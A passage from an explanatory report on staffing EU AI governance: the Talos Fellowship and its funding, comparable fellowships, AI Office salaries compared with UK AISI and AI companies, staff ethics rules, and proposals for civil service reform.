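A commenter under the fundraising post asked whether Talos fellows reduce the existential risk from AI more than the people who would otherwise have got the same jobs. A fellow who gets a job at a think tank takes it from another applicant, who may be nearly as good and care just as much about AI risk. This was the commenter's biggest question, but Talos had not included it among its main uncertainties, which included whether placements in government do more good than those in think tanks.

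The objection is weaker for the placements themselves, because Talos pays for them and many would not otherwise exist. It applies mainly to the jobs fellows get afterwards, and how much it applies depends on the employer. An AI safety think tank attracts plenty of applicants who share its aims, so a fellow's advantage over the next candidate may be small. In a Commission unit, the next candidate is more likely to be a capable generalist with no particular interest in frontier AI. If that is right, the fellowship does the most good through alumni who enter the institutions, but Talos hasn't said how many do.

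### The 80,000 Hours survey

Talos also says that a survey has "independently validated" its success by ranking it as the world's second most important source of AI policy talent. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems, published the survey as *Survey results* (2025). It asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about their hiring needs, including how people could acquire the skills to get a job.

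80,000 Hours lists, in order, six programmes that came up more than once in the answers. The online courses of BlueDot, a training organisation, are first, and the Talos Fellowship is second. MATS, a research programme for technical AI safety, is third, and the fellowships of GovAI, a UK research organisation, are fourth. The article doesn't give the number of people who mentioned each programme, so Talos may be second because of only a few answers. The list ranks recommendations for learning about AI safety in general, not where employers find their policy staff. The survey also can't confirm the 70% figure, because it included no question about what happened to any programme's alumni.

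The result is still good news for Talos, because the 38 leaders know the field and named a small European programme ahead of larger, older ones. They also found it hard to hire European citizens who understand AI, the group Talos trains. Several said someone with one to three years of relevant experience may need only a fellowship or a BlueDot course to be ready for a job outside technical research. However, the shortage means safety organisations are competing with the AI Office for the same few Europeans.

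### Dependence on one American funder

Most of the money for Talos has come from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* records its first grants, which totaled $461,069 and funded two cohorts of the old fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records a later grant of $662,378, and Good Ventures lists two more worth a combined $1,493,840. The grants total about $2.6 million.

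The arrangement let Talos grow quickly, but Talos says it now limits where fellows can go. Government bodies and some think tanks are sensitive about who pays their visiting staff, and some have rules against taking people whose pay comes entirely from one American donor. Good Ventures, which supplies the money, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz left Facebook long ago, but a ministry that helps enforce EU law against American technology companies would still find this funding awkward to explain to the press.

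Talos seems unsure how much the funding source matters. In one part of its post, it calls the lack of other donors probably the biggest obstacle to new kinds of placement. Later, it says it is still testing how important the funding source is, with early evidence that it helps but doesn't decide every case. The legal limits on who can be seconded to the Commission would apply regardless of who funded the placement.

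Talos has had mixed results in seeking other funding. Conrad appealed for money on the crowdfunding site Manifund when Talos still lacked most of its budget of about $2.9 million, but the appeal raised nothing. For 2026, Talos expected previous donors to cover about 80% of its €2.5 million budget and wanted the remaining €500,000 from new sources. It hoped to raise €200,000 of this over the winter, enough to place ten junior fellows in European government institutions.

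In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a recommended grant of $129,000 for the fellowship, which would pay for five or six junior placements (*Talos Network*, 2026). The grant makes Talos a little less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it won't do much to reassure a nervous ministry, because the Future of Life Institute is also American and campaigns openly for strict AI laws. A grant from a European foundation with no position on the AI Act would help Talos more than the same sum from another AI safety donor.

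### The programme for experienced professionals

In 2026 Talos also started the AI Policy Leaders Programme, for people well into their careers. The fundraising post gives the minimum as ten years' experience, but the eventual requirements differ by track, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026). The placement track requires eight years and leads to a 12-month paid placement at an organisation working on AI. The training track requires 12 years and is for senior people who want to bring AI governance into their current jobs.

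The autumn 2026 edition had six weeks of online sessions on Thursdays and took about ten hours a week, so participants could keep their jobs until a placement began. They also spent a week in Brussels in October. Placements in Brussels pay €5,000 a month, or €60,000 over a year, which is more than the €50,000 Talos had told donors a senior placement would cost.

Talos believes that a lack of experienced people is holding back EU AI governance, because senior recruits can lead teams and already have contacts, but it admits that this is untested. It has since called the first pilot strong, without publishing results. The programme makes most sense for people such as telecoms regulators or trade lawyers, who know how Brussels works but don't know how AI models work. An experienced AI engineer who wants to work for the EU has less to gain from a year at a think tank, and could instead apply for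 the AI Office's contract posts or enter the next specialist competition.

Talos is also testing a programme to help people found new AI policy organisations in Europe, and plans a separate cohort in February 2027. Talos alumni have already co-founded several such organisations, including CeSIA in France. These organisations can influence the EU institutions from outside, but will compete with them for staff.

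### Other fellowships

No other programme combines AI safety and EU policy in quite the same way, but two British research organisations offer shorter fellowships that overlap with it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has a team that works on the AI Act. Its summer fellowship in EU law pays £1,000 a week for ten weeks, plus £7,000 for those who move to Cambridge. LawAI says former fellows have gone on to jobs in the AI Office. The winter fellowship pays the same, but applications for 2027 have closed.

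GovAI's fellowships cover AI governance generally. Selection for the research track includes a written application, a reasoning test and a paid work test, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships* describes an applied track for people who want to go into operations, communications or policy engagement. The table is current as of early December 2026. The Policy Leaders Programme deadline comes from *AI Policy Leaders Programme*, a listing on an effective altruism jobs board.

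| Programme | Who it is for | Length and place | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos Fellowship | Graduates, preferably EU citizens | Eight weeks online, a week in Brussels and for some a placement of four to six months | Past calls closed in April and October |
| AI Policy Leaders Programme | People with at least 8 years' experience (placement) or 12 (training only) | Six weeks online, a week in Brussels and for some a 12-month placement | Close on 6 December 2026 |
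| LawAI summer fellowship in EU law | People of any nationality with a legal background | Ten weeks in Cambridge from 28 June 2027 | Close on 29 January 2027 |
| GovAI summer fellowship | Researchers and people who want to support AI governance in other roles | Three months in the UK | Closed on 22 November 2026 |

LawAI's fellowship is the best match for a lawyer who wants to work on enforcement, because fellows study the legal questions that unit A.2 has to answer. But ten weeks of research won't replace the two or three years of relevant experience that the AI Office asks of legal officers. Citizenship doesn't prevent British lawyers from applying. EU citizens may need a visa, but LawAI pays the fees.

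The School for Moral Ambition, a Dutch organisation that runs fellowships for people who want more useful careers, may start one in AI policy. It was looking for an AI policy specialist for Brussels or Paris in autumn 2026, according to its *Policy Expert AI in Europe*, but it doesn't appear to have announced a fellowship in the field.

AI safety lacks a programme built around getting people hired by the EU, though other causes have one. Impactful Policy Careers runs fellowships that teach people how the institutions work and help them apply for jobs there, but it focuses on farmed animal welfare and global health. *Impactful Policy Careers Accelerator* describes a free week in Brussels for 20 EU citizens who want to change food systems. A related group set up an online cohort in 2026 to help people in the same two fields prepare for EPSO's exams. Training for Good offered AI applicants some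 of this help in 2022. Talos could bring it back, and add practice for the CAST test, for far less than the cost of a placement.

### How many people from the field work in the institutions

*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission insiders in February 2026, gives the only published estimate of how many people in or close to the effective altruism movement work in the EU institutions. Its guess is roughly two dozen, with probably only one or two working on most of the causes it discusses.

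The paper discusses four causes: animal welfare, AI safety, global health and biosecurity. If three of them have two people each, up to 18 of the two dozen people are left for the fourth. That is most likely AI safety, because the AI Office has recruited dozens of specialists since 2024. But the paper doesn't give a figure for AI, and some of the two dozen may work on none of the four causes.

The guess is also a poor measure of the safety field because it counts people by their connection to effective altruism, and plenty of AI safety researchers have none. The AI Safety unit alone has more staff than the guessed total for all the institutions and causes, and many of them may never have been to an effective altruism event. One commenter similarly objected that the health and environment departments had long had many idealistic officials who thought much like effective altruists without knowing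 of the movement.

A guess like this also depends on whom the authors know. They have worked mainly in the Commission, so they could easily miss an assistant in Parliament or a new contract agent who doesn't go to the same events. A better figure would be the number of AI Office staff who worked on AI safety or governance before joining. The Commission could count them from their CVs, but it doesn't appear to have published the number.

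## Pay, and competition with AI companies and the UK institute

A new graduate-level contract agent at the AI Office takes home roughly €3,500 to €5,800 a month, depending on grade and on whether they moved to Belgium for the job. That is more than most think tanks and universities pay, less than UK AISI offers many of its researchers, and far less than a frontier AI company pays. Managers at the Office can do little to improve an offer, because EU law fixes the salary for each grade.

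### How a payslip is built

Every EU salary starts from a basic amount set by grade and step. Grade reflects the level of the job and the person's experience, and step rises with time served, normally every two years. The *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) contains the latest pay table, which has applied since 1 July 2025. Contract agents in function group IV start in grade 13, 14 or 16, which pay €4,449, €5,034 and €6,445 a month. A new official at AD5 starts on €6,153 a month.

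Staff then pay towards their pension and insurance. The pension contribution rose from 13.1% to 14.1% of basic salary in July 2026, according to Union Syndicale. Staff also pay 1.7% for health insurance, 0.1% for accident insurance and up to 0.51% for unemployment insurance, according to Fusion for Energy (2025), an EU agency. Officials don't pay for unemployment insurance because they have permanent jobs.

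EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. Instead, they pay an EU tax on what is left after these contributions and a further 10% deduction. The rates rise from 8% to 45%, and most of a junior salary falls in the lowest bands. Staff also pay a 6% "solidarity levy" on the part of the remaining salary above about €3,750 a month, so junior staff pay very little.

People who move to Belgium for the job usually get an expatriation allowance of 16% of basic salary. The table shows monthly pay for a single person without children. The last row is rounded to the nearest hundred because the tax and levy are estimates.

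| Euros per month | Contract agent, grade 14, no allowance | Contract agent, grade 14, with allowance | AD5 official, no allowance | AD5 official, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic salary | 5,034 | 5,034 | 6,153 | 6,153 |
| Expatriation allowance | 0 | 805 | 0 | 984 |
| Pension contribution | −710 | −710 | −868 | −868 |
| Insurance | −116 | −116 | −111 | −111 |
| Left before EU tax and levy | 4,208 | 5,013 | 5,174 | 6,158 |
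| Take-home pay, roughly | 3,900 | 4,700 | 4,700 | 5,600 |

An AD5 official earns about €6,000 a month before deductions. This figure is often quoted, for example by Euronews (2026), which doesn't specify whether it is gross or net. Pension and insurance contributions alone bring it below €5,200. Even with the expatriation allowance, a single AD5 official takes home less than €6,000, though one with a child would take home more.

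Family allowances add substantially to the pay of experienced recruits, who are more likely to have children. The monthly rates listed in the Official Journal are €527 for each dependent child, at least €241 for the household and up to €358 per child towards education costs. A contract agent with two young children would receive about €1,300 a month on top of the amounts in the table.

Union Syndicale expects pay to rise by more than 3% at the end of the year, which would add at least €185 a month to the AD5 basic salary.

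The pension contribution is a large deduction for someone who may stay only a few years. Staff need ten years' service for an EU pension, and a contract agent at the Commission must leave after six unless they pass a competition. People who leave early can normally transfer the value of their contributions to another pension scheme, but they can't spend the money in the meantime.

Pay also depends on where the job is. The EU multiplies salaries outside Brussels and Luxembourg by a coefficient for local living costs. This coefficient is 87% in both Greece, where ENISA has its headquarters, and the Italian province of Varese, where the Joint Research Centre has its largest site. A cybersecurity specialist who chooses ENISA for its indefinite contracts will earn less in euros than a colleague on the same grade in Brussels, though living costs are lower in Athens.

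### Who loses the expatriation allowance

Recruits who lived in Brussels before joining may not get the expatriation allowance. Under Article 4 of Annex VII to the Staff Regulations, a foreigner doesn't qualify if they habitually lived or worked in Belgium throughout the five years that ended six months before they started. Time spent working for another country's government or an international organisation doesn't count against them.

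For a Polish researcher who joins the AI Office in June 2027, the period that matters runs from December 2021 to December 2026. She won't get the allowance if she has worked at a Brussels think tank since 2020, but she should normally get it if she arrived in 2024. A few months abroad during a long stay won't make her eligible, because the EU courts have held that short absences don't interrupt habitual residence.

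A foreigner who fails this test gets a smaller foreign-residence allowance instead, worth 4% of basic salary according to EU Jobs Aggregator's *How EU Salaries Work*. For a contract agent in grade 14, the difference is about €600 a month for as long as they stay in the job. Someone who has already spent four years in Brussels and wants to work for the Commission therefore has a reason to apply soon.

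Anyone who has ever been a Belgian national faces a stricter rule and qualifies only if they lived outside Belgium for the ten years before they started the job. A Briton in Brussels who takes Belgian citizenship to become eligible for EU jobs therefore gets neither allowance, while one who moves from London on an Irish passport gets the full 16%. People entitled to both citizenships may want to look into the Irish one first.

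### Why managers can rarely raise an offer

A head of unit at the AI Office can't offer a particular engineer more money, as a company could, because under Article 32 of the Staff Regulations new officials start at the first step of their grade. The institution can add up to 24 months of seniority for experience, which is worth one step. At AD5, that raises the basic salary from €6,153 to €6,411 a month before deductions. András Baneth, the consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer in 2025 that rigid pay scales leave the institutions little flexibility to attract people from the private sector.

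Grade affects pay much more than step does. Article 31 normally limits administrators' starting grades to AD5 through AD8. An institution can hold competitions at AD9 to AD11, and exceptionally AD12, but only for up to a fifth of the administrators it appoints each year. Once EPSO publishes a competition's grade, everyone who passes starts at that grade, however good their other offers are.

Article 31 also lets the institutions take labour market conditions into account when recruiting officials, which is at least as justified for AI as for any other field. EPSO opened its 2026 competition for AI specialists at AD8, where the basic salary is €8,911, while it plans to recruit lawyers, including specialists in AI law, at AD7. But EPSO also required the AI specialists to have at least five years' experience, which may fully explain the higher grade. Neither EPSO nor the Commission appears to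 have said that the AI labour market influenced the grade.

The Commission used this argument most clearly in the 2025 notice for a temporary legal team leader in unit A.2, which allowed AD6 or AD7 instead of AD5 partly on the grounds of labour market conditions. AD7 pays €1,724 a month more than AD5, nearly seven times what the extra step adds. The Commission hasn't said which grade the successful candidate got.

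Qualifications and experience determine whether contract agents start in grade 13, 14 or 16. Grade 16 pays €1,410 a month more than grade 14. Candidates can't negotiate their salary, but they can make sure the Commission counts all their experience. They should collect letters from past employers before the grading decision rather than complain afterwards.

### What UK AISI and the companies pay

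UK AISI is part of the British civil service but has more freedom over pay. In 2025 it advertised research jobs with packages from £65,000 for junior recruits to £145,000 for the most senior. A technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay made up a large part of the total. That year, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in London with base salaries above £200,000, before any shares.

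The pay gap is smaller after tax, because British employees pay much more tax than EU staff. The table compares rough take-home pay for a single person, at €1.15 to the pound. The EU figures include the expatriation allowance.

| Job | Gross pay per year | Take-home pay per month, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office contract agent, grade 14 | €70,100 | €4,700 |
| AI Office contract agent, grade 16 | €89,700 | €5,800 |
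| Official recruited at AD8 | €124,000 | €7,800 |
| UK AISI researcher on £85,000 | €97,800 | €5,600 |
| UK AISI senior researcher on £145,000 | €166,800 | €8,200 |
| Anthropic engineer in London on £200,000 | €230,000 plus shares | €11,000 before pension |

A mid-career evaluator would be about €900 a month better off at UK AISI on £85,000 than at the AI Office in grade 14. In grade 16 the two jobs pay about the same, and rents are lower in Brussels. Senior people hired as contract agents would earn clearly less at the AI Office, which can offer them only grade 16. The AD8 competition would largely close that gap if the Office has official posts for the people who pass.

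The Office can't match the companies' pay at any grade. Transformer reported that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and in a few cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of this is in shares, so an Anthropic engineer in London may eventually receive far more than the salary in the table.

### The contest for staff in 2025

Pay was one of the Office's main difficulties in 2025, when Transformer looked into its hiring. Recent vacancies had offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who later became a rapporteur on the AI omnibus, said that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector in any EU country, but that "they don't compete" with what AI experts could earn.

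UK AISI was growing much faster at the time. By August 2025, two years after its launch, it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. More than a year later, the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. UK AISI had also recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It started with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million given to the AI Office, according to Centre for Future Generations figures quoted by Transformer.

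Money and the freedom to hire foreigners were only part of the British advantage. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that the institute was set up to avoid much of the usual civil service procedure and work like "great startups within government". Uuk pointed out that many of its staff could concentrate entirely on advanced models, without also having to apply a law.

At least two people moved from the AI Office to UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer, which found them through public LinkedIn posts and could have missed others. The article doesn't give their jobs or their reasons for moving. Two departures are not many for an office that then had more than 125 staff, but they would be a noticeable loss if both came from the 27 technology specialists hired the year before. Friederike Grosse-Holz had already moved from UK AISI to the AI Office. The Commission doesn't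 appear to publish how many AI specialists leave or where they go, though it could work out both quite easily.

### How much of the problem is pay

Pay is probably a smaller cause of the Office's recruitment problems than it seems. A researcher who could earn over £200,000 at an AI company but is considering the AI Office is already willing to take a large pay cut. Raising the grade 14 salary by a fifth would cost about €1,000 a month per person and still leave the offer far below the company's. The people who take the job anyway, including recruits from Google and Oxford, presumably want to enforce the law or influence how companies manage the risks.

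A pay rise would matter more to people choosing between the AI Office and UK AISI, where the work is similar and the pay gap is small enough to close. It might also persuade some Europeans to come home. Siddhi Pal told Transformer that sought-after European experts often moved to the United States for higher pay, but that others settled in London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona. Salaries in Amsterdam and Barcelona are far lower than in San Francisco, so these people must be choosing partly for colleagues, interesting employers and the city itself. Brussels has few AI companies where specialists could work later, or where their partners could work.

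Pay doesn't explain slow hiring. A candidate who takes another job after hearing nothing for nine months never gets to compare the salaries. The one-year first contract also deters candidates, and offering a longer one wouldn't require higher salaries. Because there are few European specialists, higher pay at the AI Office would partly just draw people away from think tanks and national institutes that also need them.

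*EU Civil service* (2024), a report by the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and management, found a similar pattern across the institutions: they struggled to attract certain profiles and nationalities even though their recruitment had become more flexible. IT and digital policy specialists were among the hardest to find, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors warns against risk of excessive use*, and Germans, Dutch and Austrians were the most under-represented. An Italian and a Dutch official on the same grade in Brussels get the same basic salary, so its appeal depends on each person's alternatives, which are unusually good for an AI engineer.

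Most people in AI governance have much less well-paid alternatives to the Commission. Talos's placements for professionals with at least eight years' experience pay €5,000 a month, about the same as the basic salary of a contract agent in grade 14. If the €5,000 is an ordinary Belgian gross salary, a single employee takes home little more than €3,000, while the contract agent takes home €3,900, or €4,700 with the expatriation allowance. Transformer called the Office's salaries decent by academic standards. A policy researcher or a postdoc will usually get a pay rise by joining the Commission, so the contract's length is a bigger concern for them than the salary.

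The Commission would do better to offer experienced evaluators four-year temporary contracts at AD7 than to raise pay for everyone. Existing rules allow this, provided that the Office has the posts. The basic salary would be €7,876 instead of €5,034, and recruits would know where they will be living in three years.

### Shares, partners and side jobs

People who come from AI companies have to resolve any conflicting financial interests before they start, because Article 11a of the European Union's Staff Regulations bars staff from keeping shares, directly or indirectly, that might impair their independence. The article sets no threshold in euros, so the Commission has to judge each case.

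An index fund that includes a little Alphabet and Microsoft is unlikely to be a problem, since almost everyone saving for a pension has one. But a former OpenAI engineer with $2 million in company shares would probably have to sell them, because one decision by the AI Office could change their value. Selling may be difficult if the company is private and allows sales only at certain times. Shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over are also awkward, because the engineer would still be waiting for a payment from a company that the AI Office supervises. Candidates in this position should raise the issue early, preferably before they resign.

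Money for past work is easier to keep. Article 11 forbids staff to accept outside payments without permission, except for work they did before their appointment. A bonus earned in the previous year should therefore be acceptable, even if the company pays it after the person has moved to Brussels. The test for shares still applies, so someone whose bonus comes in stock may have to sell it.

Staff also must not handle any case in which they have a personal interest, including a family one, that could impair their independence. If such a case comes up, they must immediately tell the appointing authority, which can take them off the case. This is a minor inconvenience for a large institution but a bigger one for a unit of 40 people that supervises a handful of frontier companies, where an evaluator who can't work on Google's models can't do a large part of the job.

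A spouse's job can also affect which post an official may hold. Article 13 requires officials to tell their institution if their spouse works. If the spouse's job is incompatible with the official's and the spouse won't give it up, the institution decides whether the official can stay in the post or must move to another. AI researchers often have partners in the same field, so an applicant to unit A.3 whose spouse works for Mistral, for example, has good reason to ask about this before moving to Brussels.

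Under Article 12b, staff need permission for outside activities, even unpaid ones. The Commission may refuse only if the activity interferes with the person's duties or is incompatible with the institution's interests. Teaching a machine learning course at a Belgian university should be fine. Serving on the board of a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter enforcement of the AI Act would be hard to defend, as would advising a start-up that builds general-purpose models.

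### Returning to industry

Many contract agents will have to find another job within six years, and AI companies are obvious employers for people who know how the regulator works. Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires former staff to tell their institution before they take up any new occupation, paid or unpaid, within two years of leaving. If the new job is related to their work during their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, it is considered to have accepted the move.

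Suppose an evaluator tests Anthropic's models for the AI Office until June 2029 and then gets an offer from Anthropic. The Commission might allow the move on condition that she doesn't deal with her former unit or work on the cases she handled. It could also block the move for up to two years, especially if she knew about an investigation that was still open. An offer from UK AISI or a university would raise fewer problems, though she would still have to report it. She should tell either employer that the Commission's answer may take six weeks.

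These rules make the AI Office a less convenient route into industry than UK AISI, whose staff only test models and can't fine anyone. The rules are still worth having, because if evaluators could move straight to the companies they had investigated, other companies would have good reason to doubt the Office's impartiality. Six-year contracts increase this risk because they push staff to look for their next job while they still supervise the companies most likely to hire them.

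### Proposals for reform

The Court of Auditors recommended that the institutions set a risk-based policy on when to employ temporary staff and draw up targeted plans to make jobs more attractive, according to the European Commission's (2024) replies. AI specialists would be an obvious group for such a plan. The auditors also found that the law limits how far the institutions can reward their best staff with faster promotion, according to Agence Europe.

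In September 2024 Ursula von der Leyen asked Piotr Serafin, the commissioner responsible for staff, to carry out a broader review of how the Commission is organised. The Commission set up 15 internal teams involving more than 150 staff, and an outside group of nine people under Catherine Day, a former secretary-general of the Commission. Day's group published its final report, *The future of the Commission's civil service*, with nine recommendations, on 26 October 2026. Serafin has to present his own recommendations by the end of the year.

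Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission's civil service as a case of institutional adaptation* says the group worked within the existing Staff Regulations. That all but ruled out new pay scales for AI specialists or anyone else. The group recommended improving the Commission's "hybrid" mix of permanent and temporary employment. It also criticised a culture of over-compliance, in which officials spend too much time on reports because nobody wants to take any risk, and proposed giving junior staff more authority, which would suit the AI Office's contract agents.

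The group also wants the Commission to open senior posts to outsiders, according to Europa Press' *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026). Such a policy might have let the AI Office skip its internal search for a lead scientific adviser, which failed.

Other recommendations could make the AI Office's problem worse. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the group proposed a chief AI officer for the Commission and an AI officer in each department, with their responsibilities settled by mid-2027. These officers would manage the Commission's own use of AI, not supervise companies. But many would probably come from the same reserve list of up to 240 AI specialists that the Office hopes to use, and every department would be hiring at about the same time.

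The most contentious question is how many jobs should be permanent. Guido Fawkes, a British political blog hostile to the EU, quoted Day as saying in November 2025 that the Commission had to recruit faster and find different talents, "maybe not for lifetime employment". Staff unions objected at once. In a published letter, Renouveau & Démocratie (2025) said that the Commission had promised orally not to reopen the Staff Regulations but had given no written guarantee. The union also said that Day's comments called the civil service's independence into question.

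USF (2026), a federation of EU staff unions, wants strict limits on temporary contracts and more frequent opportunities for temporary and contract staff to become officials. It describes the usual path from trainee to contractor and perhaps contract agent as a way of cheating people out of careers. The unions are defending their members' interests, but they have a point about AI enforcement. Short contracts may attract engineers who want to spend two years in public service, but the Office also needs staff who remember what a company promised several models ago. The Commission should offer both short contracts and a way for good evaluators to stay.

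Recruitment may also change. *The EU weighs axing its exam board* (Vinocur, 2026) reported in September that the Commission was considering major changes to EPSO, after the record number of applicants for the graduate competition proved "completely unmanageable". AI specialists would benefit if departments gained more say in selection, because a department can ask about AI. But a reorganisation could delay competitions again, as the change of test provider did.

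None of these proposals would let the AI Office pay a technical allowance like UK AISI's. For that, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the Staff Regulations and the CEOS, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree. Governments that want to cut administrative spending in the 2028–2034 budget would be reluctant to approve a bonus for Brussels staff, and lawyers on the same case teams would ask why they weren't getting one. For now, the Office can pay market rates only indirectly, by hiring contractors such as FAR.AI, which set their own salaries.
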